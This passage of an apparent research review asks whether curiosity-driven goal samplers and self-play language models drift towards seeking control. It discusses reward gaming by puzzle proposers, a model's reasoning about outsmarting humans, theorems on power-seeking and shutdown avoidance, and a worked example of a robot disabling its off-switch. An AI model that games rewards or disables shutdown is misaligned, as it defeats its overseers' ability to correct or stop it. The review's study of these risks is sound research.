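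The choice of goals also mattered far less than what the social peer chose to mention. Teodorescu and colleagues gave another agent goals at random from a list in which 100 of the 114 were nonsense, such as goals involving a substance with a made-up name. It scored 67.7, not significantly different from the basic agent's 71.9, because it still did varied things and learned from whatever it achieved by accident. When the peer reported everything true of the room, the agent collected about 50,000 goals, many about containers inside other containers, and scored zero on the original 14.

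### A language model that sets its own puzzles

Difficulty signals are now common in training language models. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a single model both writes programming puzzles and tries to solve them. The system runs code to check the answers, and reinforcement learning improves the model at both tasks. Several projects from 2026 use the system as a starting point or a baseline.

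The proposer's reward depends on the solver's average success rate over several attempts, r:

reward = 0 if r is 0 or 1, and 1 − r otherwise

Responses that break the format rules or fail validation get −0.5 or −1 instead. Zhao and colleagues write that tasks of moderate difficulty receive the highest reward. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) likewise describes learnability signals as peaking at intermediate success. Taken literally, however, the formula gives the highest reward for the hardest task that the solver ever gets right.

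The two descriptions are closer than they look, because the solver makes only a few attempts. If its true success rate is p and it makes n attempts, the average reward is

(1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ

The second term is the chance that every attempt fails, in which case the reward drops to zero. With two attempts, the expression equals p(1 − p). With eight, it is 0.47 at p = 0.1, 0.50 at p = 0.5 and 0.10 at p = 0.9, and it peaks at a success rate of about 26%. More attempts move the peak towards harder tasks.

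The range of tasks is narrow. Each puzzle involves a Python program, an input and an output. The solver must predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits some examples. A validity check rejects programs that crash, use certain sensitive packages or give different outputs on two runs. The instructions also rule out files, network requests, dates and any other external state.

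Solving one of these puzzles leaves nothing the model could use in the next, apart from what it has learned. The goal space therefore contains no control goals, so the system can't drift towards them however it is rewarded. Every valid puzzle does go into a store from which the proposer later sees examples, so a puzzle can influence later ones, but its reward depends only on its own success rate.

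Training the proposer wasn't crucial to the results, either. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and gave the proposer no reward, the average score on coding and mathematics fell from 46.8 to 45.4.

Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, examined how the proposer's reward affects the puzzles. They collected 800 output-prediction puzzles from different stages of training and had both the trained model and the model it started from answer each one eight times. Success rates were lower and answers were longer on puzzles from later stages. Since the same two models answered all the puzzles, the proposer had learned to write harder ones, as one would expect from a reward of 1 − r.

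Chae and colleagues also tried the reward 1 − 2|r − 0.5|, where r is the success rate. It peaks at 50% and is again zero at 0% and 100%. Using it reduced final accuracy by 2%. This is a small effect in one system, but it doesn't support the idea that 50% is always the best success rate to aim for.

### An alarming line in the proposer's reasoning

Zhao and colleagues report several worrying passages in the reasoning of a model they trained from Llama-3.1-8B. They call this the "uh-oh moment". In their printed example, from training step 132, the model plans a ludicrously convoluted Python function and then writes that the aim is to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans".

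The context suggests a more ordinary explanation for this grandiose wording than a troubling goal. The proposer's instructions ask for puzzles that demand deep reasoning from a "test subject" and describe them as an I.Q. test. Telling a model to write a puzzle that is hard to solve more or less tells it to outsmart someone. The wording also resembles much fiction and online writing about AI, which a language model could easily reproduce.

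Zhao and colleagues report these passages only for the Llama model, although their Qwen models, from another family, had the same kind of reward. This also suggests that the text was inherited. Chae and colleagues add a theoretical argument that this training can only reweight responses the original model could already produce. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, and training could still make a rare phrase common.

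Training may have made the boasting more frequent if boastful plans tended to precede harder puzzles, because reinforcement learning strengthens the whole of a rewarded response, including the reasoning. Testing this would require counting such passages before and after training, and in a copy of the model whose proposer received no reward. Without those counts, the better explanation is that the instructions prompted inherited phrasing. Either way, the passage is poor evidence of a goal preference, because the model could choose only among puzzles, none of which offered influence over people or machines.

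### Cheaper ways to score

An agent that can change its list of goals may not need new abilities or resources to raise its score. In ScienceWorld, for example, the phrase "the agent" is a valid goal that is always true, because the room's description always mentions the agent. A sampler that maximised competence could choose this goal forever.

Difficulty scores rule out goals like this one, but they still reward goals that the agent achieves only by luck, as with the flickering screen.

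Something similar has happened with language models. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, removed the filter on proposed tasks from a system like Absolute Zero. The proposer's reward was one minus the solver's success rate. The proposer began to write programs whose output depended on accidents such as the order in which Python stored items, so reasoning could not reliably predict the answers. The solver's accuracy on proper tasks was about 14% before training. It fell below 1% after training without the filter, but rose to 67–71% when the filter admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice.

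Pu and colleagues found that changing the rewards didn't help. In some runs they rewarded the solver for agreeing with its other answers to the same puzzle, without checking whether any of them was right. This reward was highest on the corrupted tasks, where the solver could most easily settle on one wrong answer. When only 5% of the tasks that failed the filter were let through, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy during training was 0.44, compared with 0.16 with the full filter.

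More elaborate rewards can also be exploited. *CompassPlay* rewards a proposer for tasks that would change the solver in the same direction as a set of reference problems would. In coding, where the proposer never saw the reference problems, this beat the Absolute Zero reward by 1.5 percentage points on coding tests and 2.7 on mathematics. In theorem proving, the proposer did see its reference theorem, and by iteration 75 of the single run, 96% of its eligible proposals were near-copies of that theorem. Under a plain difficulty reward, the share of copies fell below 1%. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) trains a task generator on a predicted score to avoid running the solver, and warns that optimising any learned stand-in for usefulness risks this kind of failure.

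Some shortcuts don't raise the reward. Zhao and colleagues once required the proposer to build new programs out of its earlier ones, hoping to make the puzzles harder. The model often just returned the earlier program's result unchanged, which added no difficulty and so earned nothing extra under a reward for difficulty. Habit may explain this better than reward gaming. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) describes a similar tendency in tasks without an automatic check, where proposers favour clean, familiar problems that resemble their original training text.

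## When does control become a means to the agent's other goals?

Most goal samplers score a goal by the agent's own record at that goal, so getting a key doesn't score higher because the key opens a door. The key can still become valuable in two ways. If the agent plans its practice over a long future, getting the key is worth more because it lets the agent practise the goals behind the door. And even if the sampler doesn't select the key as a goal, the goal-conditioned policy may fetch it on the way to another goal. In both cases control is a means to other goals, and its value depends on which other goals are available.

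### Planning for future progress

In a constructed example, a robot has ten periods of practice left. Mastering any goal within its reach takes one period and yields 0.8 of learning progress (LP), after which that goal yields nothing more. A key opens a room with twelve more goals, and learning to fetch the key is itself a goal that yields 0.8.

If the robot has two other goals on its side of the door and doesn't take the key, it gains 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 LP and has nothing to learn in the remaining eight periods. If it takes the key, it has enough goals to fill all ten periods and gains 8.0. With 100 goals on its side of the door, it gains 8.0 either way. An agent that plans to maximise its total LP would therefore go for the key in the first case and be indifferent to it in the second, although the door leads to the same place in both.

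A sampler that scores only the next goal would also gain 8.0 in the first case. The key is one of three goals it can still learn, so it gets to the key by the third period, whatever lies behind the door. The planner behaves differently when fetching the key teaches the robot nothing, for instance because it has already mastered that skill. The trip then takes a period and yields no LP.

| Local goals (constructed example) | Total LP without the key | With the key, if fetching it is a new skill | With the key, if fetching it is an old skill |
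|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 8.0 | 7.2 |
| 8 | 6.4 | 8.0 | 7.2 |
| 100 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 7.2 |

When the agent has already learned to fetch the key, the short-sighted sampler gives that goal a score of zero and picks it only in the share of practice it assigns at random. The planner takes the key if there are two or eight local goals, does equally well either way if there are nine, and leaves it if there are 100.

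Control can also be useful when the robot still has plenty to learn. Suppose it has 100 local goals and can spend one period setting up a workbench, after which it masters two goals per period. Over the remaining nine periods it gains 9 × 2 × 0.8 = 14.4, compared with 8.0 without the bench.

Interruption has a similar effect. If there is a 10% chance at the end of each period that someone switches the robot off for good, its expected total falls from 8.0 to about 5.2. A robot that spent the first period disabling the switch would gain 7.2. If the chance were 1%, the robot would do better to leave the switch alone and expect about 7.6. Over ten periods, disabling the switch is worthwhile if the risk is above about 2.4% per period. Over a hundred periods, that threshold drops to about 0.02%, so a longer horizon makes smaller threats worth removing.

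A planner that maximises absolute LP may have an easier option, because forgetting a skill scores as much as learning it. If the robot could deliberately lose its two local skills and relearn them, it could score 0.8 in every period without touching the key.

Csaky (2026) makes a related argument in *Artificial Agency Program* about an agent rewarded for how much each update to its model improves its predictions of its observations. The agent maximises the discounted sum of these rewards minus the costs of sensing, acting, computing and remembering. Csaky argues that it should relax whichever limit most holds back its future progress, and hypothesises that it will spend resources on better sensors, actuators and communication until the costs outweigh the gains. Csaky also hypothesises that, over a wide range of tasks, whatever increases learning progress tends to increase useful control,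 and vice versa.

These are conjectures in a working draft without experiments. Csaky names results that would count against them, such as an agent that never improves its sensors even when better ones would clearly help. The robot with 100 local goals is an exception that the second hypothesis allows for, because the key would increase its control but not its progress.

### What a reset erases

The key's value in these examples depends on the robot still having it in the next period, and in most experiments it would not. *Leave no Trace* (2017) describes the usual routine, in which each training episode begins from a newly drawn starting state. For a physical robot, this means a person or a fixed program puts everything back. Resets usually come every few hundred or few thousand steps, according to *Intelligent Switching for Reset-Free RL* (2024). Many standard benchmarks are episodic by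 design, and *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that games are too, because they end when the player dies or finishes.

A reset restores the world, so the key is back on its hook and the door is locked, but the policy keeps its skills and the sampler keeps its estimates. If fetching the key takes 100 steps of a 1,000-step episode, a robot that needs the key in every episode spends 20,000 of 200,000 steps fetching it. Without resets, it could fetch the key once and keep it. If training counts only the rewards within an episode, it also doesn't reward the policy for preparing for the next one by hiding the key or collecting spares.

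Experiments that reset the environment between episodes can still reveal drift, because the sampler's preferences carry over. They can also show that a policy has learned to fetch keys. But they can't show an agent building up lasting control over its surroundings, and most published experiments use resets. The block-world agents of Salge and colleagues did build up control, since their staircases stayed in place for the whole run, but those agents weren't learning.

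Resets are common partly because training without them is hard. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning via Subgoal Curricula* (2021) found that performance could be much worse with a reset every 200,000 steps than with one every 200. *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that natural settings have no reset mechanism, yet most implementations use explicit resets even in simulation.

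Some methods for training without resets also undo any gain in control. *Leave no Trace* trains a second policy to return the robot to its starting conditions. If it worked perfectly, that policy would hang up the key after every attempt. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* mentions another approach, in which the second policy seeks novelty between attempts. That policy wouldn't be specifically trained to put the key back, so two robots trained without resets could end up with very different amounts of control.

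### A neutral sampler and a policy that fetches keys

Suppose a sampler draws evenly from ten goals: "key in the tray", three block arrangements beside the robot, and six positions in the locked room. It draws the key goal 10% of the time, but a good policy fetches the key in 70% of attempts, because the six positions require it too. The sampler has not drifted toward the key goal, since it still draws all ten equally often.

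The result comes from counting goals, as it did with the cells behind the gate. Turner and colleagues prove a more general version for worlds with a finite number of states, in which the agent always knows the current state and follows an optimal policy. Their measure of control, POWER, is

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

The reward function R assigns a reward to each state, and γ is the discount rate. V\* is the largest total discounted reward that any policy can collect under R, starting from state s. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the state the agent is already in, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

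The theorem about keeping options open compares two actions, such as going left and going right at a fork. It assumes that every future available on the left has a counterpart on the right, so that swapping the labels of some states would turn the left-hand futures into a subset of the right-hand ones. It also assumes that no third action at the fork leads to either side. Under these assumptions, if we list every way of reassigning any reward function's rewards among the states, going right is optimal for at least as many entries on the list as going left, at any discount rate. If the left side offers no way back to the fork, going right also leads to at least as much POWER for most of the list.

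Turner and colleagues also prove that agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future tend to avoid shutdown if shutdown is a single state with no exit. In *Pac-Man*, for example, dying leads to one "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible outcomes. An agent driven by curiosity has a similar reason to stay alive in Atari games, because it sees nothing new after it dies.

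### From most reward functions to most draws

A constructed example shows what the theorem means for a sampler that picks single states as goals with equal probability. A robot chooses between a hatch to a hall of five cells and a door to a hall of twelve, and can't return from either. Within each hall, it can move from any cell to any other in one step. Each goal is to stand in a particular cell. The door leads to 12 of the 17 goal cells, so an optimal policy takes it in 71% of attempts.

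This greatly weakens an objection Thorstad raises in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He argues that what an agent would do if its values were reassigned tells us little about what it will do with the values it has. For example, someone who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her could in theory have had the opposite preference, but that doesn't give us reason to expect them to rob her. In a goal sampler, however, the reassignments actually happen, because the policy pursues one cell on one attempt and another on the next.

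But this reply works only for goals in the goal space, and real goals are seldom single states. "Block in the corner" is true of every state in which the block is in the corner, wherever the robot is. Reassigning those rewards freely would also produce goals such as "block in the corner while the gripper is open, or robot by the door while the screen is dark". The theorem's count includes all of these, but a designer would include almost none. How often a real policy will go for the key depends on how many goals on the actual list need it and how often the sampler draws them. If 80% of the sampler's draws were goals in the five-cell hall, the policy would go through the hatch 80% of the time, even though the larger hall offers more options.

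Requiring the policy to be optimal is also demanding. A robot in training may not have discovered the larger hall, or may be bad at opening the door. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this limit but expect their main conclusions to extend to learned policies.

Thorstad also objects with a thought experiment called Dreamland. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of connected, harmless states, such as counting sheep. An agent that enters can't leave, but Dreamland contains more states than the world outside it. By the same counting argument, most reward functions would make it optimal to enter. Thorstad concludes that either the threat is easy to remove, or a sophisticated agent would see that the new states are all much alike, in which case counting states was a poor guide from the start.

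Dreamland's effect on goal samplers depends on the signal. A sampler that draws states evenly would send its policy into Dreamland most of the time. An agent that plans for learning progress would go there only while it could still learn something from counting sheep.

### Worth having and worth pursuing

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is rational to pursue. He writes that being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. An agent that only wants to deliver milk as soon as possible would be irrational to develop new technology first. Fetching the key would likewise be irrational for the robot with 100 local goals if it learns nothing by doing so.

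Gallow asks what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were a random draw from all possible desires. He finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, towards preserving its desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival or acquiring resources. The third bias comes closest to seeking control, but Gallow stresses that having more choices later is different from having more power in any ordinary sense.

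Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the idea that power is widely useful. He treats power as the range of probability distributions over outcomes that an agent can bring about. If one option offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. But he also proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict such an agent's choices. A choice involving ten outcomes illustrates his proof. One option lets the agent rule out a single outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other lets it make a single outcome three times as likely as each of the rest.

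| Agent | Expected utility of ruling one out | Expected utility of favouring one |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (nine outcomes worth 1, one worth 0) | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please (one outcome worth 1, nine worth 0) | 0.11 | 0.25 |

Neither option gives more power in a sense that predicts both agents' choices. This matters less when a designer has written the list of goals than when the agent invents its own. Few outcomes satisfy "stand in this cell", while many satisfy "don't let the tower fall", so a designer who has listed these goals can work out which kind of control will be useful to the policy.

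Tarsney adds that power predicts behaviour better when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning that it could easily bring about almost any outcome. Power predicts behaviour less well when the agent has rivals and seeking power is risky. A robot alone in a small simulated room is closer to the first case, so simulations may exaggerate how often control is worth pursuing elsewhere.

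### When fetching the key becomes a habit

Training might also make a policy seek control for its own sake. It strengthens whatever the agent did before it succeeded, and since more resources or access help with many tasks, it repeatedly strengthens the steps that acquire control. The agent may then keep acquiring control where it serves no purpose. For example, a robot that needed the key in 70% of its attempts might fetch it before stacking the blocks at its feet, even though stacking them doesn't require the key.

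Thorstad describes an experiment with a similar result. An agent trained to open chests with keys later collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. He doubts that broadly trained systems would make this mistake and notes that many such examples involve very simple agents. But many goal samplers also train simple agents, so this offers little reassurance here.

Such a habit can look like sensible preparation, since an agent that faces unpredictable tasks may do well to keep a key handy. We can tell the two apart when the key is clearly useless and fetching it takes time. Training on varied goals should then weaken the habit, but only if the wasted trip affects the reward. Suppose stacking takes 300 steps and the trip takes 100. With a limit of 1,000 steps, the robot succeeds either way, so a reward that only records success won't discourage the trip. A limit of 350 steps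 would discourage it, and so would discounting, which makes a late success worth less than an early one.

### Can curiosity alone lead to power?

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, claim that an agent can come to seek power without any immediate reward advantage. They study AIXI, a theoretical and uncomputable agent that considers every computable environment, weighs each by the evidence and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. A variant called Self-AIXI predicts its own actions using a weighted mixture of policies, ζ, instead of searching every possible plan. Hayashi and Takahashi add a term meant to pull this mixture towards the optimal policy, π\*.

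Their derivation starts from the same kind of lower bound as the one for goal-reaching agents, except that the guess is now about the agent's actions, given what happened afterwards:

variational empowerment = mutual information − D(truth ‖ guess)

D measures how far the guess is from the truth, and is zero when they match. Hayashi and Takahashi substitute π\* for the truth and ζ for the guess, so D becomes the gap between the optimal policy and the agent's mixture. Learning closes that gap, and they conclude that learning maximises variational empowerment and that AIXI is therefore an empowerment maximiser.

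The substitution is doubtful because a policy gives the probability of an action before its outcome is known, while the bound requires the probability of the action given the outcome. Suppose the optimal policy goes left or right with equal probability. The policy then gives "left" a probability of ½, but given that the robot ended up in the left room, the probability that it went left is 1.

Even with the substitution, the conclusion doesn't follow. Reducing D to zero raises the bound to the mutual information available in the agent's current situation, but doesn't make the agent look for one where more is available. In the one-cell pit, a robot whose mixture matches the optimal policy has reached the maximum variational empowerment possible there, which is zero bits. If the reward is in the pit, the optimal policy goes in, and a term that pulls the mixture towards that policy takes the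 robot in too.

The added term also has problems. The action rule subtracts λ × ln(π\*/ζ) from an action's value. If the optimal policy takes an action 80% of the time and the mixture takes it 20% of the time, a positive λ makes that action less attractive, which is the opposite of the intended effect. The appendix describes λ as positive in one place and negative in another. According to the appendix, the term also may not affect the choice of action when the optimal policy strongly favours a single one.

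Hayashi and Takahashi present no experiments and describe their results as mainly conceptual. They illustrate the claim with an agent choosing between two regions that offer the same short-term reward, one of which allows more control. They write that an empowerment seeker prefers that region because it has more potential for discovering valuable strategies later. But that potential is a long-term reward advantage, so an agent that maximised reward over a long enough horizon would choose the same region for the same reason.

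## Can learning and control pull in opposite directions?

A drive to be informed by the world can lead an agent away from control. Information theory can measure influence both from the agent to the world and from the world to the agent, and an agent that maximises the world's influence on its own actions heads for places where it controls nothing. Hayashi and Takahashi's argument that an agent which learns also comes to seek power therefore does not extend to every drive to be informed by the world.

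### Messages in both directions

The blog post *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, 2025), about a paper of the same name, explains directed information with two people, Alice and Bob, who take turns sending messages. Mutual information is symmetric, so it doesn't distinguish Alice influencing Bob from Bob influencing Alice, but directed information does. To measure the flow from Alice to Bob, an observer predicts each of Bob's messages from Bob's earlier ones, then works out how much Alice's messages so far improve the prediction. The directed information is the sum of these improvements.

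In the paper, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) put the agent in Alice's place and the environment in Bob's. At each step i the agent takes an action Aᵢ and then receives an observation Oᵢ. Over n steps, the two flows are

empowerment: I(A → O) = Σ over i of I(A₁…Aᵢ ; Oᵢ | O₁…Oᵢ₋₁)

plasticity: I(O → A) = Σ over i of I(O₁…Oᵢ₋₁ ; Aᵢ | A₁…Aᵢ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". Plasticity is the information that flows from the agent's observations into its later actions, so it is zero for an agent that ignores its observations.

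An agent in a fully deterministic environment also has no plasticity, though this is less obvious. Its past actions determine what it will observe, so the observations add nothing to a prediction of its next action. Abel and colleagues admit that the result may look puzzling, and suggest that a measure based on the agent's memory or beliefs would avoid it.

The two flows obey a conservation law, which Massey and Massey proved in 2005:

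I(A → O) + I(O → A) = I(A ; O)

All the information that the actions and observations share is therefore either empowerment or plasticity. Abel and colleagues extend the law to any window of actions and any window of observations, given everything that happened before the windows.

### Why an agent can't have the maximum of both

Two sequences can't share more information than either can hold. If the agent has |A| possible actions and |O| possible observations, then over n steps

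empowerment + plasticity ≤ n × min(log2 |A|, log2 |O|)

This is the tension theorem for windows of equal length. (The printed version seems to count one step too few. It gives a bound of zero for a single step, although one press of a light switch can carry a bit.)

In a constructed example, a robot presses one of two buttons, and a lamp then lights up red or green. The robot does this ten times, so the bound is 10 bits.

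| Constructed example | Empowerment | Plasticity |
|---|---|---|
| The robot presses at random and the button sets the colour | 10 bits | 0 bits |
| The colour is random and the robot presses the button matching the last colour | 0 bits | 9 bits |
| The button sets the colour for five steps and the robot presses at random; then the colour is random and the robot matches it | 5 bits | 4 bits |
| The colour is random and the robot always presses the left button | 0 bits | 0 bits |

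Each button press has only one bit to divide between information about the colours the robot has already seen and new information that can affect later colours, so a press that uses the whole bit for one leaves nothing for the other. In the two rows where the robot matches the lamp, one bit is missing because no press follows the last colour.

The robot in the last row could increase either empowerment or plasticity, so more empowerment need not reduce plasticity. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment (David Abel)* (Hadi, 2026), an account of a talk by Abel, reports that he made the same point about agents far below the bound. The trade-off also applies only when both flows cover the same actions and observations, so an agent can alternate between steering and responding, as in the third row.

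According to Hadi, Abel described good exploration as first causing varied outcomes, which takes empowerment, and then responding to them, which takes plasticity. In Abel's small experiments with two-armed bandits, plasticity fell as the agent chose more randomly, and reached zero when its choices were completely random. Agents that started with optimistic estimates of both arms had more empowerment than pessimistic agents, because the pessimistic ones stuck to one arm.

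The bound also depends on the agent's equipment. *Prediction and Empowerment* (Csaky, 2026) proves a similar limit for an agent whose actions and observations are linked only through one shared channel of b bits, so that the information flowing in the two directions totals at most b bits. He notes that an agent can avoid this limit by widening the channel or separating the two directions. A better camera and a second gripper might therefore let a robot increase both its empowerment and its plasticity.

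For goal samplers, the theorem's most important restriction is that it concerns only the influence of an agent's actual behaviour. Control goals depend instead on potential empowerment, which scores the agent's position.

Suppose the robot from the sixteen-cell building has the key, and a screen shows it a randomly chosen cell to visit. If the robot always goes there, its actions carry 4 bits of information from the screen. Its realised empowerment is zero, because the screen already reveals where it will go. But it could have gone to any of the sixteen cells, so its potential empowerment is still 4 bits. An agent can therefore collect keys and remain as responsive as possible without violating the theorem.

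Learning and control can favour different goals only if the places that offer them differ. Abel and colleagues imagine a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the leftmost room, the lever does nothing and a coin toss sets the light. In the rightmost room, the mouse controls the light, and the rooms in between mix the two. If the coin's bias slowly changes, a mouse that stays in the rightmost room will never learn of the change.

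### Two states and two rooms

Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, calculate what an agent would do if it maximised plasticity and nothing else. At each step its reward is

I(S′ ; A′ | S, A)

S and A are the previous state and action, and S′ and A′ are the next ones. The reward is high when the agent can't predict the next state and then acts differently depending on which state occurs. The discount rate is 0.9. The calculation uses the true transition probabilities, so the agent does not learn them by trial and error.

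Lucas and Precup's smallest problem has two states and two actions. In state 1, action 0 leads to state 0 and action 1 keeps the agent in state 1. In state 0, the agent's action does not affect the next state. The plasticity-maximising policy takes action 1 in state 0 and action 0 in state 1. Lucas and Precup report that this policy has about 0.92 bits of plasticity and 0 bits of empowerment.

If state 0 leads to both states equally often, the uncertainty about the agent's action at a random moment is 0.92 bits. But the definition of plasticity also takes earlier actions into account. Action 1 always follows action 0, which lowers the figure to about 0.67 bits per step.

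This policy's empowerment is necessarily 0 bits because it always takes the same action in the same state. Once an observer knows the state, the action adds no information. Lucas and Precup prove that their objective always has an optimal policy of this kind. A robot that fetched the key in exactly the same way on every attempt would also have zero realised empowerment, so the zero isn't evidence that an agent avoids control.

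The agent's movements are better evidence. State 1 has 1 bit of potential one-step empowerment and state 0 has none. The plasticity maximiser leaves state 1 as soon as it can and, under the same assumption of equal odds, spends only a third of its time there. The policy that maximises realised empowerment stays in state 1 two times out of three, so it spends 60% of its time there. It sometimes leaves because an agent that never varied its choice would transmit no information.

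The larger test is a grid of 35 cells with two rooms and a river. In one room, every action sends the agent to a random cell in that room. In the other, the agent moves wherever it chooses. A separate bridge leads to each room, and if the agent misses both bridges, the river carries it to the bottom of the grid and the episode ends. In simulation, the plasticity maximiser heads for the bridge to the room with random moves.

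An empowerment maximiser should do the opposite. It has zero empowerment at any horizon in the noisy room, as in the random room described earlier, but 2 bits one step ahead in the deterministic room, away from the walls. Lucas and Precup don't run an empowerment maximiser in these rooms, so this prediction rests on the definition of empowerment. It needs no delicate assumptions, though, because the agent has no control at all in the noisy room.

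This refutes the claim that every drive to be informed by the world is a drive to control it. Suppose a goal sampler chose between "enter the noisy room" and "enter the deterministic room", and only the deterministic room raised its empowerment. Uniform sampling would pick the deterministic room, the control goal, half the time. A sampler that maximised plasticity would never pick it, so its share of control goals would be 50 percentage points below the uniform baseline.

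### Reacting is not the same as learning

No common goal sampler maximises plasticity, though, and high plasticity doesn't mean an agent is learning. In the noisy room, the agent can keep reacting to each random cell with a different action without getting better at anything. Csaky warns in *Artificial Agency Program* that high plasticity may reflect purely reactive control. He reports plasticity together with a measure of internal change, such as how far the agent's parameters moved or how many learning steps it took.

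A sampler based on learning progress (LP) would treat the rooms differently. Suppose each goal is to reach a particular cell and the noisy room has twelve cells. With ten moves per attempt, an agent there would reach its target by luck about 58% of the time. Practice would not change that rate, so the true LP would be zero. In the deterministic room, practice could raise the agent's success rate to 100%.

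| Worked out from the definitions | Noisy room | Deterministic room |
|---|---|---|
| Plasticity per step | Up to 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Empowerment, one step ahead | 0 bits | Up to 2 bits |
| LP on reaching a cell | 0 | Above zero until the agent masters the cell |

An accurate LP sampler would therefore leave the noisy room for the deterministic one, as an empowerment maximiser would. The robot would be learning there even though its plasticity was zero, so plasticity and learning can each occur without the other. But the sampler and the empowerment maximiser would diverge once the robot could reach every cell, because LP would fall to zero and empowerment would not. If LP were badly estimated, the sampler could also keep choosing goals in the noisy room, because lucky successes can look like progress.

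The two-room experiment is even weaker evidence about other samplers. One that seeks coverage would try to visit the cells of both rooms, and one that prefers moderately difficult goals might favor the noisy room for its 58% success rate. Neither preference follows from the world's influence on the agent's actions.

Csaky separates knowledge from control more directly by proving that an agent can have any amount of one and none of the other. A robot that reads a sixteen-position dial behind glass learns 4 bits but can't change anything. A robot with four light switches can produce sixteen patterns, which is 4 bits of empowerment, without learning anything about what is behind a locked door.

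He also proves that control can replace knowledge. If a robot is rewarded for predicting where the dial will end up, and the glass is gone, it can turn the dial to zero without looking and predict zero. Rewarding accurate predictions leads to control here, but the robot learns nothing about the original setting and destroys the evidence of it. A reward for identifying the original setting would favour looking before turning the dial.

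Sometimes an agent has to gain control before it can learn. Csaky lists line of sight, physical contact and authorisation among the conditions an agent may need to bring about before it can make an informative observation. A robot rewarded for finding out what is in the second room may have to fetch the key and open the door. If the door has a window, the robot can look through it without fetching the key.

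## What do agents and people choose when they set their own goals?

Researchers have observed people and AI agents without assigning them a task. Such a study can reveal drift only if the participants chose their own goals, the researchers know which signal guided those choices, and a baseline shows how often participants would have chosen control goals without any preference for control. None of the following studies meets all three conditions. The most informative ones observed people playing games. Adults tend to choose options that open up further options, although they may do so because they want the discoveries that follow.

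### Twenty minutes in Crafter

*Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du et al., 2025) compared adults, children and reinforcement-learning agents in a simplified version of Crafter, the *Minecraft*-like game that Zhang and colleagues used to test OMNI. The human participants watched a short video about the controller's buttons, then played for up to 20 minutes with no stated objective or visible score. The researchers analyzed data from 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12. They had recruited 51 children but excluded those under 8, who found the game too hard, and those who didn't finish an episode or got too much advice from onlookers.

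They also trained 13 agents on each of three rewards for a million steps. APT rewarded agents for reaching varied states, and NovelD rewarded them for crossing from familiar states into unfamiliar ones. The third reward was for staying alive and for achievements such as making a pickaxe. Other agents acted at random. The study had no agent that maximised empowerment.

For each player, the researchers calculated entropy, information gain and empowerment. They represented the player's situation by the object in front of the player, the inventory and any recent improvement in health, food, water or energy. They ignored movements.

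Entropy was H(S) = −Σ p(s) log p(s), where p(s) is the share of time the player spent in situation s. It was high for players who spread their time over many situations. Information gain was high for players who took actions they had rarely tried in the same situation. An action tried N times counted as log(1 + N), so the first attempt added about seven times as much as the tenth. For empowerment, the researchers used the channel-capacity formula with a horizon of one step and estimated the effect of each action from the player's own experience. They treated untried actions as having random results, then summed empowerment over all situations.

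Adults scored higher than the APT and NovelD agents on every exploration score, and they had higher entropy, information gain and empowerment than any group of trained agents. Among both adults and children, players who unlocked more achievements also had higher entropy and empowerment. In the 2025 paper, information gain did not correlate with achievements in either group. In the journal version, *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2026), it does in adults but not in children. Children may try many actions that have no effect, which raises their information gain without unlocking anything. The researchers present these correlations as fitted lines, significant at the 5% level, rather than as coefficients.

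None of this shows that the players were seeking influence, because anyone who advances through Crafter's technology tree gains influence on the way, whether they want novelty, achievements or influence itself. In a simplified version of the game, a player with an empty inventory who faces a tree can either collect wood or change nothing, which makes two outcomes, or 1 bit. With some wood and a table nearby, the same player could also make either of two tools, which makes four outcomes, or 2 bits. Each tool then makes other actions effective. The same problem affects MAGELLAN's results in Little-Zoo and is common in games generally. *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (2018) notes that progress in a game usually goes along with increasing empowerment.

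The agents' results support this explanation. NovelD agents had more empowerment than the children and about as much as the agents rewarded for achievements, although neither group of agents was rewarded for influence.

### Why entropy levels off and empowerment doesn't

In all groups, entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising steadily. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that seeking varied states may be more useful early in exploration and seeking control more useful later. If players did change their priorities in this way, it would resemble drift toward control.

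But the way the two measures are calculated could produce the same pattern. Entropy grows with the logarithm of the number of situations a player has visited, whereas total empowerment is a sum over those situations. If a player spends equal time in each situation and each one has 1 bit of empowerment, doubling the number of situations doubles total empowerment but adds only 1 bit of entropy.

| Situations visited (constructed example) | Entropy | Total empowerment |
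|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.6 bits | 100 bits |
| 200 | 7.6 bits | 200 bits |
| 400 | 8.6 bits | 400 bits |

If a player discovers new situations at a constant rate, their entropy curve will flatten but their empowerment curve won't, even if their priorities never change. This would also explain why Lidayan and colleagues found that empowerment rises more steeply among players with high entropy. The trained agents, whose rewards stayed the same, showed the same pattern over time.

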